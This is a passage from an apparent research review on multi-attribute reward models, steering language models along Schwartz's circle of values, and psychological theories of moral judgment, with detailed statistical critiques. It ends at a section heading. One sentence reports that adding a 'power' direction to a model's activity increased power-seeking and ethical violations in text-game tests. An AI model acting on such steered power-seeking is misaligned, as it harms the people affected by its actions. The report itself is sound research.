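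| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Expected accuracy of a judge of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.94 | 89% |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 67% |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 56% |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 52% |

A reward model could appear to judge correctness very well without checking any facts, because correctness and helpfulness ratings are strongly correlated. The correlation was lower, at 0.85, in the original HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that it rose because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so factual errors mattered more to how helpful an answer was.

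Part of the correlation probably comes from the raters. Agreement between two people on the same attribute was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If each published rating averages three people, its reliability is about 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92. If the errors in the two ratings were independent, the correlation between them would be at most about 0.92, even if the underlying qualities were identical. The observed correlation of 0.94 is slightly higher, which suggests that the errors are related. The same people gave both ratings, so someone who overrated an answer's helpfulness probably tended to overrate its correctness too.

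To train assistants, the NVIDIA researchers combined three of the predicted ratings into a weighted sum:

0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence.

Correctness had the largest weight in the score, but PPO training on that score reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 60.3% to 56.3%. The researchers suspect this happened because their training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test. DPO training on the same data, using only the helpfulness ratings to decide which answer was better, raised accuracy to 63.2%.

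The follow-up paper *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared a reward model trained on all five attributes with one trained only on helpfulness. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench, with 93.0 against 92.4 overall and 94.6 against 94.0 on the Safety section. The extra ratings may still help a developer understand a score, but they did not make the model more accurate on this benchmark.

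The high Safety scores are surprising because none of the five attributes measures safety. In the original experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 92.8 on Safety. The same network scored 81.2 when trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which includes explicit harmlessness comparisons. This looks like positive transfer from helpfulness to harmlessness, the opposite of the 2022 result. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may implicitly associate helpful answers with safe ones. The guidelines also told raters to flag unsafe content, which may have influenced their ratings. Yet the same network scored 56.8 on Safety when trained on the original HelpSteer data, which has the same five attributes. Whether helpfulness labels carry over to safety therefore depends on the prompts, the answers and the care of the raters, and is hard to predict from the attribute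 names alone.

### Nineteen scores from one network

ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that did well on LLMBar's trick questions, has many more separate scores. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it from an ordinary reward model with a single score. They removed the scoring layer, froze the rest of the network and fitted 19 new linear scores to ratings from eight datasets. Five of the scores concern code, several others measure some form of helpfulness or general quality, and only one is for safety.

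A second, smaller network reads the prompt and assigns the scores weights that add up to 1. A question about weapons can thus give more weight to safety, and a mathematics problem more weight to correctness. Most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. The final score is

R = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − kᵢ · r_verbosity),

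where gᵢ(x) is the weight of score i for prompt x, and kᵢ is chosen to make the adjusted score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM computes each score as a linear function of the same last-layer numbers, so for any one prompt the weighted total is also a linear function of them. It is therefore equivalent to an ordinary reward model whose scoring layer changes with the prompt. Bai and colleagues suspected that their large models trained on mixed data similarly applied different standards to different prompts.

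On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built from. Its accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on Chat Hard, from 87.8% to 92.2% on Safety and from 86.4% to 97.3% on Reasoning. The main network did not change, so its last layer must already have contained information behind these gains that the original scoring layer did not use. The weighting network learned from ten sets of preference pairs, including mathematics and code. A single new scoring layer trained on the same pairs might also have improved accuracy, so the gains don't show that scoring values separately is the best way to extract that information.

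### Whether different values use different parts of the network

A reward model's score is a sum of contributions from its parts. In a network with 32 layers, each layer adds the output of an attention block, which gathers information from other words, and of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. If w is the scoring layer and h is the list of numbers it reads, then

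score = w · h = w · h_input + Σ (w · attentionₗ + w · MLPₗ) + constant,

where l runs over the layers. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, used this breakdown to find the ten components that contributed most on RewardBench pairs for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. He compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with a single score.

The lists for any two values overlapped by 0.82 to 1.00 in Skywork and by 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, by the measure that Tanwar and Atanasova used for neurons. With lists of ten, an overlap of 0.82 means nine shared components. Even ArmoRM's least similar lists, at 0.43, share six, while two random lists of ten would share only one or two.

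Nadaf concludes that the single-score model uses the same components for every value, while the multi-objective model, ArmoRM, uses more specialized ones. The way ArmoRM was built makes this doubtful. Its main network came from an ordinary single-score model and stayed frozen while the 19 scores were fitted, so training on several values cannot have made its components more specialized. Nadaf's software also replaced the 19 scoring directions with their plain average, ignoring the prompt-dependent weights. The comparison is therefore between one direction in each of two different networks. Computing the overlap separately for ArmoRM's safety and helpfulness directions would be more informative.

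A component can also contribute a lot to the score without the model depending on it. Nadaf tested this on one pair of answers per value by replacing a component's output on the better answer with its output on the worse one and measuring how much the score changed. In Skywork, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26, and in ArmoRM it was close to zero. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last MLP contributed most but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing the first MLP changed the score by 30 points. The early layers process every text, so they would probably matter for any value.

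### Whether any reward model leads on every value

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that no reward model ranked near the top on all six values in its benchmark, MRMBench. If judgment carried over easily between values, the best judge of one value would tend to be the best judge of the others. The six values are harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. The researchers froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict the label for each value from the model's last-layer numbers. The test therefore measures whether the information is present, even if the model's own score doesn't reflect it.

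The most striking failure was on harmlessness, where UltraRM-13B scored 54.5% and a Llama-2 baseline of the same size scored 78.1%. But the classifier may have learned nothing in this case. RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, also scored exactly 54.5%, and it scored 45.5% on a harder version of the test that divides the harmful answers into two classes. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if 54.5% of the answers were harmful and the classifier called every answer harmful in the first version and harmless in the second. Five models built from different base networks also got exactly 90.9% on complexity, which also suggests that their classifiers always chose the most common label. Some of the differences in rank may therefore reflect how the classifiers were trained more than they reflect the reward models.

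In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested the judgments directly. They collected real users' requests in 37 situations for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and used answers from 14 language models. GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers, and human annotators agreed with its preferences on 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. In the harmlessness test, the better answer isn't always a refusal, because the ratings also distinguish between two safe answers. Besides ordinary pairs, the benchmark has a best-of-N test, which a judge passes only if it scores the best answer above every other answer on a list.

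The 19 judges include reward models and general language models prompted to compare answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on helpfulness in both tests but ranked only 12th on harmlessness in the best-of-N test. GPT-4o led on harmlessness in both tests, perhaps partly because a closely related model had produced the labels. ArmoRM ranked 8th on helpfulness and 14th on harmlessness in the best-of-N test, even though it has a separate safety score and did well on RewardBench's Safety section. That score was trained on data that labels answers only as safe or unsafe, so it has little basis for choosing between two safe answers.

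### How choosing the best models can create a trade-off

The best-of-N results for the ten judges with the highest overall scores seem to show a conflict between the two values.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Rank | Harmlessness | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.639 | 7 | 0.682 | 1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.645 | 5 | 0.649 | 3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.604 | 10 | 0.674 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.705 | 1 | 0.518 | 10 |
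| Mistral Large | 0.678 | 3 | 0.583 | 6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.629 | 8 | 0.603 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.648 | 4 | 0.558 | 8 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.679 | 2 | 0.543 | 9 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.626 | 9 | 0.563 | 7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.640 | 6 | 0.614 | 4 |

The published table leaves out Skywork-Reward's helpfulness score, but the model's overall score implies a value of about 0.629. If d is the difference between a judge's two ranks, the squares of d add up to 276, and the rank correlation is

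1 − 6 × 276 / (10 × 99) = −0.67.

Among these ten, then, better judges of helpfulness tend to be worse judges of harmlessness. Across all 19 judges, however, the correlation is +0.55.

Choosing judges by overall score can produce this reversal. A judge that is weak on one value can reach the top ten only if it is strong on the other, and a judge that is mediocre on both doesn't make the list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it with 0.518 on harmlessness because its helpfulness score was high. ArmoRM scored nearly the same on harmlessness, 0.497, but its helpfulness score of 0.636 was too low.

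The effect can be large even when two abilities are unrelated. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and only the half of the judges with the highest sum of the two stays in the sample. The sum and the difference of the abilities are independent, so the selection leaves the variance of the difference unchanged. It reduces the variance of the sum to 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of its original value. The correlation between the abilities in the selected half is then

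(0.36 − 1) / (0.36 + 1) = −0.47.

If the correlation among all judges is +0.55, the same calculation gives about +0.11 for the selected half. Selection could remove most of the positive correlation, but it probably wouldn't produce −0.67 on its own. With only ten judges, selection and chance together would usually give a correlation between roughly −0.6 and +0.7, and −0.67 is slightly below that range. Some of the best judges may therefore specialize in one value. The calculation is approximate, since real scores don't follow a normal distribution. Among the nine judges that missed the top ten, the correlation is +0.67, which suggests that weak judges differ mostly in general ability.

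The ordinary pairs show much less sign of a trade-off, with a correlation of +0.08 among the top ten and +0.69 among all 19. The +0.08 depends heavily on Skywork-Critic-70B, whose harmlessness score is listed as 0.614 in both tests. The best-of-N test should be harder, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Without that judge, the top-ten correlation on ordinary pairs falls to −0.27, while the best-of-N correlation hardly changes, at −0.70. Training one network on different mixtures of labels, as Bai and colleagues did, is a better way to look for a conflict between values because it doesn't depend on which models made the list.

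## Strengthening one of Schwartz's ten values and measuring the other nine

Another way to look for conflicts between values is to strengthen one value in a model and measure what happens to the others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people's basic values form a circle, in which neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict. If a model's values are organized the same way, strengthening power should also strengthen achievement and weaken concern for the welfare of all people. GPT-4o roughly follows this pattern when a prompt tells it to value power. It is harder to show that the change comes from the model's own judgment rather than its knowledge of what power-minded people are like.

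### The circle of values

Schwartz's values are broad goals that people also use as standards for judging acts. The table lists them in their order around the circle, where the last is next to the first.

| Value | What it gives weight to | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
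| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking norms | conservation |
| Tradition | the customs of one's culture or religion | conservation |
| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Power | status and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | pleasure | between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | novelty and excitement | openness to change |
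| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) uses survey data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Each person read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to take care of those close to them, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each one was like them. Researchers subtract each person's average rating from their ratings, calculate how the values correlate across people, and draw a map that puts strongly correlated values close together. The values form a rough circle on this map.

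Subtracting the average makes some negative correlations inevitable. Ten scores that always add up to zero have an average correlation of about −1/9, even if no two values conflict. The evidence for the theory is therefore the order of the values around the circle, which researchers have found in hundreds of samples. These surveys compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person came to care more about power. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) also points out that real arguments can express values that are in tension, so the circle doesn't restrict what a single text can express.

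### The Value Alignment Tax study

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, tested on a large scale how strengthening one value affects the others. They had GPT-4o-mini write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene, it wrote one action expressing each of 56 narrower values, such as wealth or social order, and one suppressing it, for a total of 29,568 actions. In one scene, a father is making breakfast. The action that expresses hedonism is pouring plenty of maple syrup on the pancakes, and the one that suppresses it is cooking for the children when he would rather have coffee.

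Four language models rated the actions in 9,002 held-out items on a five-point scale, before and after steering. Chen and Shen converted the ratings to numbers from −1 to 1 and reversed the sign for actions that suppressed a value. The gain is then

gain = average score on the target value after steering − average score before.

The steering prompt defined a value and gave two, four or eight examples of decisions that consistently supported or opposed it. The prompts in the main experiments were meant to strengthen security and weaken power, hedonism and stimulation. For the last three, a positive gain evidently means the value became weaker, although the printed formula doesn't reverse the sign for them. Each cell below shows the gain with eight examples, followed by the coupling, which measures how much the values shifted together.

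| Model | Security (strengthen) | Power (weaken) | Hedonism (weaken) | Stimulation (weaken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.44 / 0.10 | 0.51 / 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.13 | −0.14 / 0.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.45 / 0.09 | 0.56 / 0.12 |

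To measure coupling, Chen and Shen first calculate how much each value's score shifts on each item. R(u, w) is the rank correlation across items between the shifts in values u and w. Then

coupling = √(sum of all 100 squared entries of R) / √10.

As printed, this can't be less than 1. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten diagonal entries alone contribute √10 / √10 = 1. The reported values for these prompts, with two, four or eight examples, are all between 0.09 and 0.15. The paper's diagrams of R leave out the diagonal, and the calculation probably did too. In that case, if the 90 remaining entries have a typical size r,

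coupling = √(90r² / 10) = 3r,

so the typical correlation between shifts in two values is only about 0.03 to 0.05.

Correlations this small can arise by chance. The correlation between two unrelated lists of N numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√N. If each of the 9,002 test items is a separate row, chance would give correlations of about 0.01 and a coupling of 0.03, well below the reported figures. If each row combines all the items from one scene, there are only about 80 rows, and the coupling expected by chance rises to 0.34, well above the reported figures. With between 400 and 1,100 independent rows, chance alone would produce the reported range. Chen and Shen also recalculated the coupling on random samples of 80% of the scenes and found that it varied little. That doesn't rule out chance, because an average over 45 pairs of values is fairly stable even when every correlation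 is noise.

Using all 9,002 items as rows is also a problem because each action was written for one narrow value, while the formula needs a shift in all ten values for every row. If the calculation fills in zeros for the other nine, two values never shift in the same row, which produces a correlation even if neither value influences the other. If each value accounts for a tenth of the rows and four in five of its shifts go up, the rank correlation between any two values is about −0.04, which is as large as the reported correlations.

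The coupling is also almost unrelated to the gain, with a correlation of about −0.1 across the 16 combinations in the table. With four examples, GPT-4o-mini's gain on hedonism was 0.02 and the coupling was 0.14, while the largest gain, 0.83 for Gemini, came with a coupling of 0.13. If changes in the target value were causing changes in the others, larger changes in the target should usually produce more coupling.

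Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO. They write that fine-tuning reached higher gains than DPO with only modest increases in coupling. Their figures for power show the reverse. DPO had an average gain of 0.093 with a coupling of 0.135, while fine-tuning had an average gain of −0.011 with a coupling of 0.118. Fine-tuning did better on stimulation (0.253 against 0.081) with nearly the same coupling. When used to strengthen security, both methods made the model favor it less.

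### Why coupling does not test the circle

Chen and Shen conclude that their measure recovers Schwartz's circle, because the values with the most coupling are next to each other. They name conformity, tradition and security as frequent examples. Three values chosen at random from a circle of ten would be adjacent one time in twelve, so their adjacency is weak evidence unless many independent experiments show it.

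The coupling also ignores direction. Squaring the correlations gives the same result whether two values rise together or one rises as the other falls, and the theory predicts which of these should happen. Keeping the sign of the correlation wouldn't be enough, because if steering toward power lowered universalism by 0.3 on every item, the average change would be large but there would be no variation for a correlation to measure. The relevant number is the average change in each of the other values. Chen and Shen define a measure that divides this change by the gain on the target, but their tables report only the gain, the coupling and how evenly the coupling is spread.

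One of their examples goes against Schwartz's circle, which predicts that weakening power should strengthen benevolence, if it affects it at all. Before steering, a model at a crowded health fair offered to guide families and watch their children. After steering against power, it waited quietly and let the families manage on their own. The researchers chose this example because the change was large, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

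### Steering GPT-4o toward each value

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, report the average changes that the theory requires. They collected 520 answers to real questions from users and advice seekers, and had about 46 people rate how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. The same people filled in a standard values questionnaire. An answer counts as a test of power if its similarity ratings have a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters care about power.

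The researchers then told GPT-4o in a prompt that it valued power, gave it a definition, and asked it to rate the answers in the same way. Its power score rose by 0.55 and its achievement score by 0.49, while universalism fell by 1.10 and benevolence by 0.86. They repeated this for all ten values. The table averages the results by distance around the circle, with the ten values evenly spaced.

| Position relative to the target | Average change in score |
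|---|---|
| The target itself | +0.47 |
| One step away | +0.25 |
| Two steps | −0.02 |
| Three steps | +0.03 |
| Four steps | −0.23 |
| Five steps (opposite) | −0.18 |

This broadly fits the theory. A value that rose under every prompt couldn't create the pattern, because each value contributes equally to the average at every distance. But there are large exceptions. Steering toward security raised self-direction, on the other side of the circle, by 0.84, more than it raised security itself. Steering toward benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08.

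Han, Choi and colleagues interpret the benevolence result as a sign that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of that value. But benevolence was already among its highest scores before steering, so it may have had little room to rise. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) recommends checking whether a model can recognize which value a text expresses before asking whether it endorses that value. That check would help here, because a model that confused benevolence with security might produce the same result.

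The scoring may also create part of the pattern. People who care about power tend to care about achievement too, so the same answer can count toward both scores. If GPT-4o agrees more with that answer, both scores go up, even if the model has no general tendency to link the two values. Testing each value on answers that correlate with that value alone would remove this overlap.

### Value directions inside models

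The circle also appears in models' internal activity. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) collected a model's answers to more than 26,000 questions from real users and sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. To get a direction for that value, they took the model's average internal activity on answers that expressed it and subtracted the average on answers that didn't. They did this once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts to prioritize the value, then extracted what the two directions had in common.

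For Qwen2.5-7B, a two-dimensional map of the ten shared directions captured 72.5% of the variation between them, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions of equal length. The values clustered roughly as Schwartz's groups predict, with a fit (R²) of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups. If this figure compares four average positions with the corners of a square, it is weak evidence, because four random points would reach an average fit of 0.5 when the map can be rotated, resized and mirrored. The better evidence is that all ten positions matched the theory significantly more closely than random arrangements did.

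Adding the power direction to the model's activity also increased power-seeking and ethical violations in a test based on text games, while adding the benevolence direction reduced both.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether such directions also change related values as the circle predicts. They used 20 values based on a later version of the theory. Some of their methods derived a direction from differences in internal activity, as above. Others adjusted the direction until the model chose the desired answers. Both kinds strengthened the target value about equally well.

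Only the directions derived from internal activity followed the circle. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between their similarities and the theory's predictions was 0.27 to 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for the directions optimized for behavior. The published p-value for the best result, below 10⁻¹³, was calculated as if all 190 pairs of values were independent, but the pairs come from only 20 directions, so the evidence is weaker than that. Some training examples had labels for several values, which could make neighboring directions look similar. When the researchers favored examples with a single label, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained.

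The methods that followed Schwartz's circle also had more predictable side effects, tending to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. The optimized directions showed little of this pattern. A developer can therefore strengthen one value by about the same amount with or without the side effects the theory predicts, so success on the target value is weak evidence of how neighboring values will change.

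### Shared judgment or knowledge of people

A model could produce the circle without judging different values by a common standard. Its training texts describe many ambitious, pious and adventurous people, so it can learn what such people tend to say and answer a questionnaire as one of them would. When told that it values power, it may rate equality lower because it has learned that power-minded people tend to do so.

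Rozen and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. When they gave six language models a values questionnaire with its ordinary instructions, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. When they told the models to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, the correlations between values closely matched the circular pattern found in people.

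*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) reports similar results from seven models, each prompted with one value at a time. The similarity between the models' maps of the ten values and the human map ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, while random maps would average less than 0.2. The models also reproduced many of the links between people's values and their behavior, such as which charities they support. Flan-T5-XXL, a model from 2022, matched the human map about as well as the much newer GPT-OSS-120B, so reproducing the circle doesn't seem to require advanced judgment.

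The internal directions don't settle the question either, because a direction for power could represent what the model favors or what it knows about how power-minded people talk. The correlation with the circle was also weaker in the version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to follow instructions, which is closer to the assistants people use. The best method reached 0.33 in that version, instead of 0.51.

Side effects may also be less visible in the advice a model writes than in its questionnaire answers. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) prompted a model to emphasize two values that mattered to a particular user and had 51 people rate its advice on a six-point scale. Ratings for the targeted values rose by 0.19 points, while those for other relevant values rose by 0.01 and those for irrelevant values did not change. But the averages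 for the other values combine neighboring and opposing ones, so increases in some could have canceled decreases in others.

To separate judgment from role-play, researchers could train a model on choices that favor one value without naming it or describing a person who holds it. They could then measure the average change in each of the other nine values and compare it with the change after training on randomly labeled choices. Chen and Shen's experiment with fine-tuned and DPO-trained models comes closest to this. Fine-tuning against stimulation gave an average gain of 0.253, which is large enough to justify looking for side effects. If Schwartz's circle of values holds for the model's own judgments, its scores for tradition and security should have risen.

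## Behavioural evidence on whether people judge all wrongs by one standard

Language models learn about values from human writing, and researchers disagree about whether people themselves judge all wrongs by one standard. Someone who condemns theft, incest and flag-burning may apply the same test to all three or a different test to each. In experiments, people judge wrongs less harshly when they result from failing to act than from acting, and this holds in nearly every moral domain. But intent seems to matter more when people judge injuries than when they judge violations of purity. People may therefore use some of the same steps of judgment across moral domains, but not all.

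### Four accounts of moral judgment

The psychologist Elliot Turiel's social domain theory separates moral rules from conventions. Dungan and Young give murder and wearing pajamas to class as examples in *Understanding the adaptive functions of morality from a cognitive psychological perspective*. People think murder is wrong everywhere, whereas a rule about pajamas holds only where a group has adopted it. In this theory, rules against harm are the typical moral rules.

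Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, suggest that the difference may be one of degree. They asked 535 participants about eight behaviors each, all concerning convention, fairness, harm, generosity or purity. They measured how far participants had internalized each rule, for instance by asking whether participants would follow it for its own sake. Rules about harm generally scored highest and conventions lowest, with the other three kinds in between.

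Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each is supposed to have evolved to solve a different problem, such as looking after vulnerable children (care) or avoiding disease (purity). *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) says that to count as a foundation, a concern must be common in people's judgments of others, evoke automatic emotional reactions, appear in many cultures, show signs of being innate and have a solid evolutionary explanation. None of these criteria requires a separate mental process for each foundation. Dungan and Young criticize the theory for this, because without such a requirement one could keep dividing wrongs by their content without limit.

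Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and colleagues developed the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that every moral judgment is based on perceived harm. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people understand all wrongs through a single mental template. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, describe this template as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. They point out that people who read "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" think the man did something immoral, although "gish" is not a word. Immoral acts also break norms and arouse negative feelings, but spitting in one's own soup at a restaurant does both too, so Schein and Gray argue that perceived harm is what makes an act immoral rather than merely odd or disgusting.

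The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that anything unifies moral judgments. In *The Disunity of Morality* (2016), he compares morality with memory, which researchers once treated as a single ability and now divide into several, such as remembering facts and remembering events. He and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley considered whether moral judgments are unified by their content, how they feel, their force, their form, their function or the brain mechanisms behind them, and concluded that none of the six unifies them. In *Is moral phenomenology unified?* (2008), Sinnott-Armstrong argues that descriptions of how moral obligations feel, such as that they feel like demands, either leave out some obligations or are too broad to capture anything special about morality. If he and Wheatley are right, researchers can't assume that a finding about judgments of injury also holds for judgments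 of impurity without testing both.

### How well the foundations separate in questionnaires

Much of the evidence for separate moral foundations comes from questionnaires. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies in which liberals gave more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weighted all five more evenly. Schein and Gray reply that both groups judge by harm but disagree about what is harmful. For example, a conservative who values chastity may believe that its loss damages families or souls.

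The standard questionnaire has 30 items, six for each foundation. If the foundations are distinct, five underlying factors should explain which answers go together. Researchers often measure how well such a model fits with the comparative fit index, which compares the model's errors with those of a model in which no two answers are related. A perfect fit scores 1, and the usual threshold for a good fit is 0.95. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) reports that five-factor models of the full questionnaire scored between 0.68 and 0.88 in earlier studies. In the paper's sample of 2,039 people in the UK, a five-factor model scored 0.72 and a two-factor model scored 0.70.

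Zakharin and Bates reached 0.96 with a model that has 232 adjustable parameters, compared with 100 for the five-factor model. It keeps care and fairness, but splits loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community, and separates religious sanctity from disgust at unnatural acts. It also adds factors for the two question formats, two broad groups of foundations, political leaning and a general tendency to give high ratings. The last factor could reflect general moral concern or just a habit of agreeing. The model did about as well on the half of the sample that the researchers had set aside, so the extra parameters did not just fit noise. However, it scored only 0.93 among Chinese students.

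The correlations between foundations can be higher than they look, because measurement error weakens them. *Moral Foundations and Obesity* reports a correlation of 0.66 between care and fairness in about 250 people who answered a Spanish version. The reliabilities of the two scores, estimated from how well their items agree, were 0.67 and 0.72. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of their product:

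0.66 / √(0.67 × 0.72) = 0.95.

By this estimate, care and fairness were almost the same thing in that sample. The same correction raises the correlations among loyalty, authority and purity from between 0.59 and 0.68 to roughly 0.84 to 1. The correction may be too large if the items for one foundation measure several different things.

The two groups of foundations can be much more distinct from each other. In *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality*, the average score for care and fairness correlated at only −0.12 with the average score for loyalty, authority and purity, among 110 people. These two samples therefore give more support to two broad kinds of moral concern than to five.

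Atari and colleagues designed a new questionnaire, partly to address such problems. They replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality (reward according to merit), and tested it on 3,902 people in 19 nations. The two foundations correlated at only 0.21 on average, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A person's view on equal incomes therefore only weakly predicts whether they think hard work deserves more pay.

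The six foundations separated fairly well, partly because of how the researchers chose the items. They kept 36 of 116, dropping many that did not fit the intended foundation or that fit several. Even so, an item about treating the body as a temple was more closely tied to authority than to purity. The strongest purity items were about chastity and virginity. When the researchers looked for clusters among the six scores, they found a single cluster in 16 of the 19 nations. Ireland and New Zealand had one cluster for care and equality and another for the rest, while in Peru equality clustered with purity.

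None of these results shows how many standards a person uses. Even if everyone judged by harm alone, purity would separate from care on a questionnaire if people disagreed about whether premarital sex was harmful. And six independent standards would still produce correlated scores if some people preferred strong answers to any question. Schein and Gray accept the foundations as categories of values, comparable to genres of music, but deny that each has its own mental mechanism. Questionnaires can't settle that disagreement because they show which concerns go together across people, not how any one person reaches a judgment.

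### Whether people see harm in "harmless" wrongs

Harmless acts that people still condemn would be counterexamples to dyadic morality. Haidt and others have offered stories about consensual incest and eating a dead pet dog as examples. They argue that people condemn such acts intuitively and invent victims afterwards to justify themselves. Schein and Gray object that researchers decided these acts were harmless, while many participants saw harm in them. They add that the stories are strange, and that strangeness itself makes an act seem more immoral.

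People do see harm in impure acts, but they also see impurity in harmful ones. *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* reports average ratings from 393 people:

| Type of act | Rated harmful | Rated impure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm violations | 5.09 | 4.19 |
| Purity violations | 4.14 | 5.70 |

Participants gave the purity violations a harmfulness rating of 4.14, so they did not consider them harmless. But if this supports the idea that purity judgments rest on harm, the impurity rating of 4.19 in the top row equally supports the idea that harm judgments rest on purity. People may give a bad act high ratings on any negative quality. Deutchman and Yang found even more overlap, since people rated the forbidden behaviors in their purity group about as harmful as those in their harm group.

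A stronger test is whether perceived harm explains condemnation. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray ran three studies of disgusting acts, including supposedly harmless purity violations. The more disgusting people found an act, the more they condemned it, but this link shrank, and in many cases disappeared, once the researchers took perceived harm into account. They conclude that disgusting acts seem immoral to the extent that they seem harmful.

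The same pattern can arise when perceived harm has no effect on condemnation. Suppose disgust causes people to condemn an act, with a correlation of 0.5, and condemning it then causes them to call it harmful, with a correlation of 0.8. Disgust and perceived harm will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With perceived harm held constant, the standardized link between disgust and condemnation is

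(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.21.

The link falls from 0.5 to 0.21, so harm appears to explain more than half of it. But the link could fall all the way to zero if condemnation ratings were noisy and harm ratings measured the same condemnation more precisely. Dyadic morality itself predicts that seeing harm leads people to condemn an act and that condemning it leads them to see harm, so its supporters can't rule out this explanation on theoretical grounds.

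Studies that change how harmful an act seems would be more informative than studies that only measure it. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives smoking as a historical example. Many people saw smoking as a personal choice until it became clear that secondhand smoke harms children. This fits the theory that people judge all wrongs by harm, but attitudes to smoking also changed for other reasons, and one case in which harm clearly matters doesn't show that it always does.

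In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray say that their studies "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". Supporters of the theory replied in another post for the society. They granted that reducing all moral concerns to harm would be an exciting simplification, but asked whether it is too good to be true. Schein and Gray also dispute Haidt's charge that people invent victims after judging an act wrong. They cite experiments in which people saw harm in "harmless" wrongs before they had time to reason. These results make deliberate invention less likely, but a quick judgment that an act is wrong could still produce a quick impression of harm.

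The breadth of Schein and Gray's definition of harm also makes their theory hard to test. The victim can be a group, the environment or a soul, and the damage can be spiritual defilement. Someone who thinks that premarital sex defiles the soul is then judging by harm according to their theory and by purity according to the other, and both theories predict the same answer. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* criticizes the theory for calling harm a loose template while also describing the conditions for it as necessary and sufficient. It argues that research on categorization supports neither description, because people's categories shift with context.

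### Omissions and side effects

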